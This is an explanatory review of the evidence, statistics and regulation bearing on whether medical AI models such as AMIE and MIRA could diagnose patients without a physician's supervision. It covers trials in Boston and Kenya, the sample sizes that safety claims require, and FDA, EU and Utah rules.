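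In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on his field's long experience of measuring the quality of care. Hospitals have often improved a process that seemed linked to good results, such as following a guideline, without improving patients' health. Most of the studies behind the *JAMA* essay measure processes: the questions asked, the tests chosen and the diagnosis listed. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI assistant improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

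The Kenyan system assisted clinicians, so the result is no stronger an argument against autonomy than against assistance. But if a better plan on paper can leave patients no better off, MIRA's lead of almost ten points in diagnostic accuracy could also matter less than it seems.

An average accuracy score can also hide **rare catastrophic mistakes**. If a model makes such a mistake with one patient in 1,000, a study of 574 cases will more likely than not contain no example. If one did occur, it would lower the score by the same amount as a mislabelled bladder infection.

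Whether review helps also depends on how severe the errors are. In the first example, the doctor removed 5 errors and added 10, which still reduces total harm if the removed errors are, on average, more than twice as harmful as the added ones. In the g-AMIE trial, the physicians who tended to worsen the system's diagnoses also added urgent care that its drafts had lacked, which is a hint that review might work this way.

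This doesn't automatically favour the doctor, since doctors cause disasters too. In a reply, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, though Emanuel has also conceded to Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose. So there is no reliable figure for either side of the most important comparison, which is serious harm per thousand patients with and without the doctor.

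**A better combination** might beat both. The third premise concerns doctors who see a model's answer and then decide, but that is only one way of using two opinions. The MIRA study contains some useful information here. From the two accuracy figures and the exact P value that Ferber and colleagues report (0.000287), it is possible to work out how often MIRA and the board-certified physicians were right about the same patients:

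| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 |

MIRA misdiagnosed 38 of 311 patients, and a physician working separately had the right answer for 18 of those 38. At least one of the two was right for 291 patients, or 93.6%. So removing the physicians would lose the correct diagnosis for nearly half of the patients MIRA misdiagnosed.

That benefit is hard to obtain. For 66 patients, exactly one of the two was right, and in 48 of those cases it was MIRA. Anyone settling these disagreements would have to choose correctly more than 73% of the time to do better than always accepting MIRA's answer. A doctor defending their own first answer probably wouldn't manage that. A further test or a specialist might, and a disagreement is a good reason to seek either. But a physician would first have to assess every patient independently, which takes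 at least as much time as ordinary care.

Other arrangements need less of the doctor's time. A service could send physicians only the cases where the model is unsure, as in the chest X-ray study described earlier, or have another company's model check its answers. Emanuel and colleagues are probably right that a tired doctor glancing over a very accurate model's answers will add little. That is a reason to change the doctor's role, but researchers haven't made the comparisons needed to show whether removing the doctor entirely would work best.

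### Wachter and the doorman

Robert Wachter answered the essay in August with a post, "On Straw Men and Doormen". He then published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. The two sides agree on much. Wachter accepts that AI, given a curated set of facts, will often do better than humans at diagnosis and management, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way.

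Wachter disagrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler about whether AI can get the facts from a patient. Wachter cites a trial by Bean and colleagues in which chatbot users rarely arrived at the diagnosis that the chatbot could make on its own. Emanuel and Baker-Butler call this "just a bad study". They argue that the participants were healthy people describing someone else's illness, who could report "the worst headache" of a patient's life as just a bad one, while a real patient would say what they felt.

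This objection has some merit, but the control group was also role-playing and still did better at naming conditions. The objection also applies to the evidence Emanuel and Baker-Butler offer instead, which comes from AMIE's simulated consultations. Specialists rated AMIE above physicians at drawing out the patient's complaint (97% favourable against 50%) and past medical history (85% against 50%). The patients in those consultations were actors who had learned their parts better but were also describing someone else's illness.

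The ratings may not mean much for diagnosis either, since AMIE diagnosed about as well from the physicians' transcripts as from its own.

The better evidence for letting a model diagnose alone is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment, then a physician saw the patient. Judges preferred the AI's recommendations to the physicians', although the physicians had access to the AI's. This answers the claim that AI can work only from facts a human has curated. It doesn't settle whether the physicians could have been left out, because they may not have read the AI's recommendations, and a physician saw every patient before treatment began.

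Wachter thinks that Emanuel and colleagues overlook how much physicians do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment, and that patients will continue to value this other work. Similarly, a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover that he also watched for trouble, hailed taxis and knew the guests.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that an unnecessary doorman doesn't kill anyone. They compare supervised medical AI to cars with automatic safety features and a human driver, which they say still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless taxis would. If doctors make care less accurate, patients get a doctor's company but their health suffers.

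The comparison with cars is helpful partly because it shows what evidence medicine lacks. People can count crashes and deaths on real roads, with and without a driver, while the studies in the *JAMA* essay mostly count correct answers. If someone showed that patients died less often when no doctor intervened, most of Wachter's argument would no longer hold. Until then, it is hard to say how much the doctor's presence reduces accuracy.

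Prasad suggests that hospitals could separate choosing treatment from comforting patients. He guesses that an oncologist might spend 5% of the week in long conversations about the end of life, and he argues that the person offering comfort doesn't have to be an oncologist. A model might choose the treatment while a nurse with a good bedside manner visits the patient at home. This answers Wachter's point about kindness well, but it works less well for noticing things. A nurse who sees that a patient looks much sicker than they seemed in the chat needs the authority to stop the plan, but then a clinician is supervising the model again.

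The two men's views are closer than their exchange suggests. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that they and Alon Bergman have proposed a licensing system for autonomous clinical AI, modelled on the one for doctors.

### What the professional bodies say

The American College of Physicians wants AI limited to a supportive role in clinical decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to make the same point. In August 2026, the week the essay made the news, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework for the physician's role. According to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), the framework accepts that individual tasks will change but describes the physician's responsibilities as "remarkably stable". The responsibilities it lists include human connection, clinical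 judgement, oversight of the technology, weighing competing risks, and fitting decisions to a patient's circumstances and goals.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wired* report, includes his more substantial objections, that some of the studies in the essay are only simulations and that some contradict its conclusions. Emanuel answered that the essay is a prediction about four years from now, when AI will be much more advanced.

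That answer is partly reasonable. GPT-4 scored 42% and o1-preview scored 89% on the same management cases, so a verdict on models can quickly become outdated. But a forecast of better models can't justify removing clinicians today, and better models won't by themselves provide evidence about patients' outcomes.

The AMA's framework describes the role of physicians but doesn't show that patients do better when physicians have the final say. Doctors' organisations also have an interest in the answer, just as the Khoslas do. Parsons and Rodman make a stronger professional argument. They accept that AI increasingly matches doctors at diagnosis but maintain that a human must answer for treatment decisions, as UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports. Adam Rodman was a senior author of the *Science* study, so he is very unlikely to have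 underestimated the models.

In the autumn, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Landi (2026) describes physicians' angry response in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*. Even taken literally, Kennedy's remark was about second opinions, so it supports using AI to assist doctors, or to let patients check on them, more than replacing them.

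### Access, cost and "economy class"

That same week, the consulting firm McKinsey asserted that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care. If this is even roughly right, autonomy could free a lot of doctors' time for patients who need it more. Requiring a physician to approve every case limits that benefit. By the earlier estimate for g-AMIE, the physician can then handle about one and a half times as many patients as before, which would not end a serious shortage. Wachter also discusses the cost of human care in an interview with Walker and Gorenstein (2026), *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*.

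But Wachter's book *A Giant Leap* also contains the best-known objection. He expects physicians using AI to provide the top tier of care, and AI alone to become medicine's "economy class". The fear is that wealthier patients will keep their doctors while everyone else gets a chatbot. Emanuel and colleagues think the opposite, that the model alone will provide the better service.

An invented example helps separate the two disputes. Suppose 10,000 people need a diagnosis and doctors can see only 4,000 of them. A doctor with AI is right 95% of the time, AI alone 88%, and people with neither 50%.

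- Doctors with AI for 4,000 people and nothing for the rest: 6,800 correct diagnoses.
- AI alone for everyone: 8,800.
- Doctors with AI for 4,000 people and AI alone for the other 6,000: 9,080.

If Emanuel and colleagues are right and the doctor lowers the accuracy to, say, 85%, the third arrangement yields 8,680 and AI alone for everyone becomes the best choice. So their third premise determines what should happen to people who already have a doctor. The other 6,000 gain from the model on either view, as long as it is better than what they would otherwise do, such as searching the web.

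The access argument is therefore strongest for people who would otherwise go without care, and it doesn't justify taking a doctor away from anyone. The "economy class" objection is strongest for patients who could see a doctor but whose insurer has a reason to move them to a cheap autonomous service. In the example, each 1,000 people moved would mean 70 fewer correct diagnoses. Sandle (2026), in *AI and healthcare*, thinks first or economy class may matter less than whether the technology brings good medical expertise to more people. A health service can find out whether the model is extending access or replacing doctors by recording, for each patient who uses it alone, whether a doctor was available and whether the patient was free to choose one.

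## What testing with real patients has shown and what it must still show

Whether a model working alone would help people without a doctor depends on how often it is right about real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, a preprint released in March 2026, reports on a study of AMIE that ran in a Boston clinic from April to November 2025.

### One hundred watched conversations

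Patients who had already booked an urgent care visit chatted by text with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A supervising physician watched every chat live on a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if someone was at risk of harm, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if its advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

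The researchers began with ten patients and read every transcript before recruiting more. In all, 114 patients started a conversation and 100 finished. Two of those missed their visit, which left 98 for the analysis.

No supervisor stopped a conversation, but three made remarks. One asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the later *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

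The first two remarks matter most for unsupervised use. In both cases, a physician thought that a question or a warning was missing, and a patient alone with AMIE would have gone without it. Nobody came to harm, and the patient with the worrying symptoms didn't have the emergency.

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list contained that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%). The 90% figure is relevant to a clinician who uses the whole list as a reminder, but a patient with no clinician is more likely to act on the first suggestion, so 56% is closer to the accuracy to expect from unsupervised use.

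AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient. Physicians rated these plans and the clinicians' own without being told which was which.

| Plans out of 98 | AMIE | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rated favourably for safety | 91 | 93 |
| Rated unfavourably for safety | 2 | 0 |
| Rated favourably for appropriateness | 81 | 92 |
| Top mark for practicality | 73 | 91 |
| Top mark for cost-effectiveness | 66 | 86 |

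The clinicians' lead was statistically significant for practicality and cost, but not for safety or appropriateness. When the raters compared the two plans directly, they preferred the clinician's for 26 patients and AMIE's for 25, and rated the plans equal for the rest.

The similar safety ratings are reassuring, but they don't establish that the plans were equally safe, because two unfavourable ratings in 98 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The plans were also hypothetical, because the researchers stored them without showing them to patients or clinicians.

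The cost result fits AMIE's tendency to over-test in the 2024 heart study, and the blinding may have hidden part of that tendency. To hide who had written each plan, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them all into a template with exactly two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps. A plan with a long list of tests could therefore seem to include fewer.

### What the Boston design leaves open

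Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there is no comparison group to show whether AMIE changed anyone's health.

The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, so the 100 completed conversations cover about 7% of them. People over 60 made more than half of all the visits, but at least half of the participants were under 50. None of the patients who used AMIE turned out to need emergency care, so under-triage had very little chance to occur.

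It is also hard to exclude risky patients by their stated reason for coming. Two people who had booked for another reason told AMIE about a problem related to pregnancy or mental health, and the researchers had to remove them. An unsupervised service that screened people this way would get such patients too.

AMIE's list could also influence the diagnosis used to grade it. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 patients and had read AMIE's output for 44 of them. In 25 of those 44 cases, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If a clinician read the list, recorded AMIE's first suggestion for a cough, and the cough cleared up, the chart would match AMIE's suggestion even if the cough had a different cause.

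A test would expose some of these mistakes, but tests confirmed only 46 of the 98 final diagnoses. AMIE scored somewhat higher on the other 52, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its score would be higher on those cases if its list had influenced the clinicians, but also if those illnesses were easier to diagnose.

The comparison between AMIE and the clinicians is also unequal because the clinicians could examine the patient and open the medical record, and most of those who returned surveys had read AMIE's work. In effect, the study compared AMIE alone with clinicians who often had AMIE's help. Few studies make that comparison. In this one, the clinicians' plans were cheaper and more practical, with no clear difference in the diagnoses.

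The researchers also switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through the study, after 50 encounters, because it had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, which is plausible, but the published results combine encounters from both models.

AMIE's stated confidence rose during each conversation, whether or not its leading diagnosis was right. Its uncertainty was about the same in successful and unsuccessful conversations. A clinic that used this measure to decide which patients to refer to a doctor would choose little better than at random. Other measures, such as whether repeated runs agree, might work better, but they would need testing on real patients first.

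Clinicians who had read AMIE's output found it helpful in 75% of cases and somewhat harmful in one case. The study gives reasonable support for a supervised AMIE interview before a visit, but almost none for removing the visit.

### A safety net in Nairobi

The largest body of evidence on assistance in working clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks the record while the officer fills it in. It doesn't talk to patients, and the officer makes every decision. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and a red one interrupts with a warning that the officer must acknowledge.

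*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had used the tool. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, a large effect for a tool that only comments on notes. The reductions amount to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

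Part of the improvement may be better note-taking, though. The physicians could judge only what the officers had written down, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. This is a particular concern for the biggest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

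Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but more than 60% didn't answer. Among those who did, 3.8% of the patients whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

The study suggests that much depends on how a clinic introduces a tool. In the first month, officers using the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, almost as often as officers in the comparison group, who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed each officer how they ranked. The unresolved share fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

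Officers with the tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. This is more encouraging than the Polish colonoscopy study's result, but nobody tested whether the officers kept the improvement without the tool.

### Better notes without a clear gain in health

The randomised Kenyan trial that Ranji cites then tested how almost the same tool affected patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a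 missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw number went up slightly, and the decrease appears only after the adjustment. Adjusting is sensible because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. But because the direction of the effect depends on the adjustment, the result is weak evidence that patients benefited.

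The officers' written work did improve. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were clearly more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious harm to the tool, which cost about four US cents per patient.

Several factors may explain why better decisions on paper didn't clearly improve health. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so there were few failures left to prevent. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, and its care may have been better than average. Officers also ignored much of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the officer's choice about whether to follow it was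 justified in just 28.4%.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for software that comments on notes. Their result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. It should also temper claims about autonomy, because most patients treated by a model working alone would get better anyway too.

### Other trials that followed patients

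Most of the other randomised trials published by late 2026 measured the process of care. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. *Accountability for large language models in health care* reports that, among 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, the average consultation fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14 and patients found communication easier. Patients did equally well using the chatbot alone or with help from staff.

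This supports letting patients complete an interview unaided when a specialist sees them next. It is less clear that a three-minute consultation is good for them. The specialist may have skipped questions the chatbot had already covered, or had less time to notice anything it had missed.

In another trial, a generative model assessed the quality of sepsis care in two emergency departments so staff could get quick feedback. According to *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, doctors followed the treatment standard more often, but deaths did not fall. The trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths, and the evidence that following this standard saves lives is weak.

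An older kind of AI has produced a better result. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which software read each patient's ECG and warned the doctor if the risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Most of the reduction was among patients whose ECGs the software had marked as high risk.

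That system was not a language model and never proposed a full diagnosis, but the trial shows that researchers can measure whether medical AI saves lives when the outcome is common enough and the warning is specific. A trial of a dialogue model might do best to start with patients who have a complaint such as chest pain, where a missed diagnosis soon leads to measurable harm, rather than with everyone who comes to a clinic. The risk of that harm is also why a clinician should stay involved during the trial.

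### How many patients a safety claim needs

The Boston study had no safety stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could be well above zero. If a model causes a certain event in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. Statisticians call the answer the rule of three:

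95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

- With no events in 100 conversations, the rate could be as high as 3%, or 30 per 1,000 patients.
- With no events in 50 conversations, roughly the number each of the two Boston models had, it could be 6%.
- To exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 conversations with no events.
- If one event does occur, they need about 4,700 to exclude the same rate.

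Before expanding AI Consult, Penda's staff audited 100 random cases from an early version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. In the later randomised trial, the panel judged 42 of 1,000 outputs (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two results come from different versions and reviewers, and the second covers only outputs with red warnings. Still, finding no unsafe advice in about 100 cases could not have ruled out a rate of 3%.

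The rule also applies only to patients like those in the sample. If a nurse has already screened out emergencies, three thousand uneventful conversations wouldn't show how a model handles them. Counting the chats that a supervisor stopped is also an imperfect substitute for counting harms, since a supervisor can miss a dangerous omission as easily as any other reviewer.

A low rate of harm isn't enough to justify removing the clinician either, because clinicians miss diagnoses too. The relevant question is how much worse the model might be. Researchers can answer it with a non-inferiority trial, which sets the largest acceptable increase in advance and tests whether the data exclude it. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of patients needed in each is:

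*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the true rate of missed diagnoses, which the formula assumes is the same in both groups, and *d* is the largest acceptable increase in that rate. The 1.96 means a model that is worse by *d* has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 means a model that is as good as the clinicians has an 80% chance of passing.

Suppose clinicians miss 10% of diagnoses, and a health service would accept a model that misses no more than 12%. A trial to test this would need *n* = 7.84 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,500 patients in each group. The Boston study had 98 patients and no second group.

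Even if a trial of that size succeeded, there could still be almost 20 extra missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Whether that is tolerable depends on which diagnoses are missed. Halving the margin to one percentage point would quadruple the number of patients needed, to about 14,000 per group. Ruling out a doubling in the rate of a catastrophe that happens to 1 patient in 1,000 under ordinary care would take about 15,700 patients per group.

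Trials that randomise clinicians instead of patients need still more patients, because one clinician's patients tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by increasing their sample size by half, which would turn 3,500 patients into about 5,300. Deaths and hospital admissions were so rare among their patients that they estimated a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on such events. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

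No research team is likely to supervise 139,000 conversations live, so some of the evidence about rare harm will have to come from services already in use. Those services should be introduced in stages to limit the damage if the model is worse than expected.

### From old records to monitoring

The first stage tests the model on **past records** with known outcomes, so its mistakes hurt nobody. Researchers can use thousands of cases and include far more strokes or torn aortas than one clinic would see in years. This shows where the model lacks knowledge or recommends needless tests, but not whether it would have obtained the facts from the patient.

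In **silent running**, the model works on current patients while its output stays hidden. This gives a realistic rate of false alarms, because the model is tested on unfinished notes and on the ordinary mix of patients, most of whom are not seriously ill. Penda did this for its comparison group, so it knew how many red warnings those officers would have received. A dialogue model can be tested only partly this way, because someone has to talk to the patient. The model can follow a transcript of the clinician's interview and record its own diagnosis, but this doesn't test the questions it would ask. AMIE's hidden management plans in Boston were a form of silent running within a supervised study.

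**Supervised use** tests those questions with real patients for the first time. Supervisors should record every chat they stop and every question or warning they add, because each addition is something the patient would not have received from the AI alone. This stage also exposes practical faults. Penda learned only by watching officers work that AI Consult slowed down badly when many of them used it at once. Supervisors can then move gradually from watching chats live to reading each transcript before the patient acts on the advice, provided the patients include some who need emergency care.

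Only a randomised comparison can show whether the model makes patients better or worse off. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the usual designs, which compare physicians with models, physicians with and without a model, and models with and without physicians. A trial combining these designs would compare clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together, which the earlier trials did not do. The primer also describes a trade-off in choosing what to measure. A model's effect on a written diagnosis is easy to trace but may not matter to the patient, while death matters a great deal but has many other causes.

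For the model-alone group, researchers could begin with low-risk complaints and have a nurse call every patient within a day or two. This would protect the patients, but the trial would then test the model plus the call, and a service that later dropped the call could not rely on the result. The Included Health study that Schaekermann and Chen announced will compare AI with standard practice, but how much it shows about AI working alone will depend on what clinicians do in the AI group.

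The last stage, **monitoring**, continues for as long as the service runs. Rare harms and changes in the patients or the software appear only in large-scale use. At Penda, any member of staff can report a safety concern, and a clinical team reviews it. An unsupervised service has no clinician to notice that a patient came back worse, and a patient who is harmed may go elsewhere, so the service would need to check hospital records or follow up a random sample of users.

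Such follow-up has to be thorough. Penda's routine telephone calls reached fewer than 40% of patients, while the research staff in the randomised trial kept in touch with about 99%. If patients in hospital are less likely to answer, the routine calls will make a service look safer than it is.

### When an update requires new tests

All of this evidence comes from specific versions of specific systems. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. That is likely, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are well behind the leading models of late 2026. But a higher average score doesn't guarantee that every kind of error has become rarer. An update might correct 20 mistakes and introduce five new ones that could be fatal.

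How much a service should repeat depends on what has changed:

- **A new base model**, including a faster or cheaper version of the old one, should repeat the old cases and then run silently beside its predecessor on the same patients. Physicians can concentrate on the cases where the two disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 3,000 patients, that is 150 cases to review.
- **New prompts, warning thresholds or guidelines** need the same checks on a smaller scale. Penda found that setting the threshold for warnings too low quickly produced so many that clinicians might start ignoring them.
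- **New kinds of patients**, such as pregnant women or speakers of another language, require supervised use with those patients, however good the earlier results were.
- **A new role** requires a new randomised comparison. Trials of AI Consult as an assistant can't show that GPT-4o would be safe on its own, because an officer could reject its advice and often did.

A silent comparison with the old model isn't enough to test a new base model that interviews patients, because the old model will have chosen the questions. The new model also needs a period of supervised conversations. By the rule of three, 300 conversations without a serious event would exclude a serious-event rate above 1%. That is a reasonable check before a service returns to lighter supervision, but 300 conversations are far too few to justify removing supervision for the first time.

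Testing must also be fast enough to finish before the model is obsolete. At the Boston clinic's pace of 100 conversations in about seven months, 3,000 conversations would take more than 17 years. Penda's trial enrolled over 9,000 patients in 12 weeks, because the tool was part of the ordinary record system and no physician had to watch each visit. A health service that wants to know whether a current model is safe will need a set-up closer to Penda's, with several clinics ready to begin as soon as a new version is released.

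## Who may permit an unsupervised diagnosis and who answers for it

A model could pass every test described so far and still not be legally allowed to diagnose a patient alone. In the United States, a company offering that service has to satisfy both the federal government, which regulates the software as a product, and the states, which each decide who may practise medicine.

### When advice to a doctor escapes device rules

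The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include diagnostic software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The agency's current reading of that exemption is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law. Software escapes the device rules if it meets all four of these conditions:

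1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG tracing.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results, written reports and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

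The version of AMIE in the 2024 heart study used written reports, so it would probably meet the first condition. The 2025 version, which accepts a photograph of a rash or an ECG, would not, and neither would versions that analyze video of a patient. Adding one feature can therefore turn an exempt assistant into a regulated device, even if a doctor still makes every decision.

The FDA loosened its approach in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency previously took a narrow view of software that gives a single answer. It now says it won't enforce the device rules where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that gives a clinician a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values.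 The program may name a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable, provided the clinician reviews and finalises it. This closely resembles using AMIE for a second opinion.

Urgent decisions are different, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning. The device rules would cover a program that predicted a heart attack within 24 hours for the woman with chest tightness, but might not cover one that estimated her long-term cardiovascular risk. The FDA's reason is automation bias, which it says includes a clinician's failure to act because the software gave no prompt.

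The reasoning fits the evidence on how clinicians use advice, but the fourth condition concerns only what the software makes possible, so a product could meet it even if most of its users never check anything. In Qazi's trial, the planted errors misled physicians who could have checked them.

### When the advice goes to the patient

If the same program gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, it fails the third condition and counts as a device under the FDA's guidance. Being a device doesn't make it illegal, but the company may need the agency's authorisation before selling it. The FDA chooses not to enforce this requirement for some kinds of low-risk software.

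Regulation depends heavily on the purpose a company states for its product, which may help explain why OpenAI insists that ChatGPT Health isn't for diagnosis or treatment. A company that openly offers a diagnosis invites closer regulation than one whose general chatbot gives the same answer under a disclaimer. This serves patients poorly, since the first company is more likely to have tested its product as a diagnostic tool.

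FDA authorisation wouldn't give the software a medical licence either. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the law firm Dinsmore's commentary on a Utah programme, identifies the chief legal concern as software making clinical judgements and prescribing, which state law reserves for licensed professionals. An assistive model avoids this problem because a licensed person makes the decision. A state that wants to allow unsupervised diagnosis has to change its licensing law or agree not to enforce it.

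### The European Union's two layers

European law separates the two uses less sharply. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation normally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, whether or not a doctor reads its output first. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent assessor must examine the product before the company can sell it.

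The EU's AI Act treats medical devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each diagnosis. It generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a facial recognition match, before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for medicine. So a company could argue that a model may diagnose alone while staff monitor the service and can shut it down. That probably wouldn't be effective oversight of thousands of simultaneous conversations, because the staff would usually see a mistake only after the patient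 had acted on it.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The device rules already apply.

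### What Utah lets software decide

Utah was the first American state to let software make a prescribing decision that normally requires a clinician. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, and the service began in January 2026. The terms appear in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed although it is labeled a draft.

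A patient who wants to renew a prescription proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national network for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit the software's guidelines, it can approve a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days and send the prescription to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change the treatment. Medical Economics reports that a renewal costs $4, and that patients whose requests the AI doesn't approve can have a free video visit with a physician.

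The agreement excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs. The original list had 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and the state has since removed one. Many are vitamins or allergy tablets, but the original list also included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm and can also disturb it.

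Physician review decreases in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

This order is sensible, but the samples are small. By the rule of three, if reviewers found no dangerous renewals among 1,250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 24 in 10,000. The last phase would find rare errors slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 renewals would include ten dangerous ones, and the monthly samples would contain, on average, at most one. The agreement also relies on pharmacists and patients, who can ask for a physician at any time.

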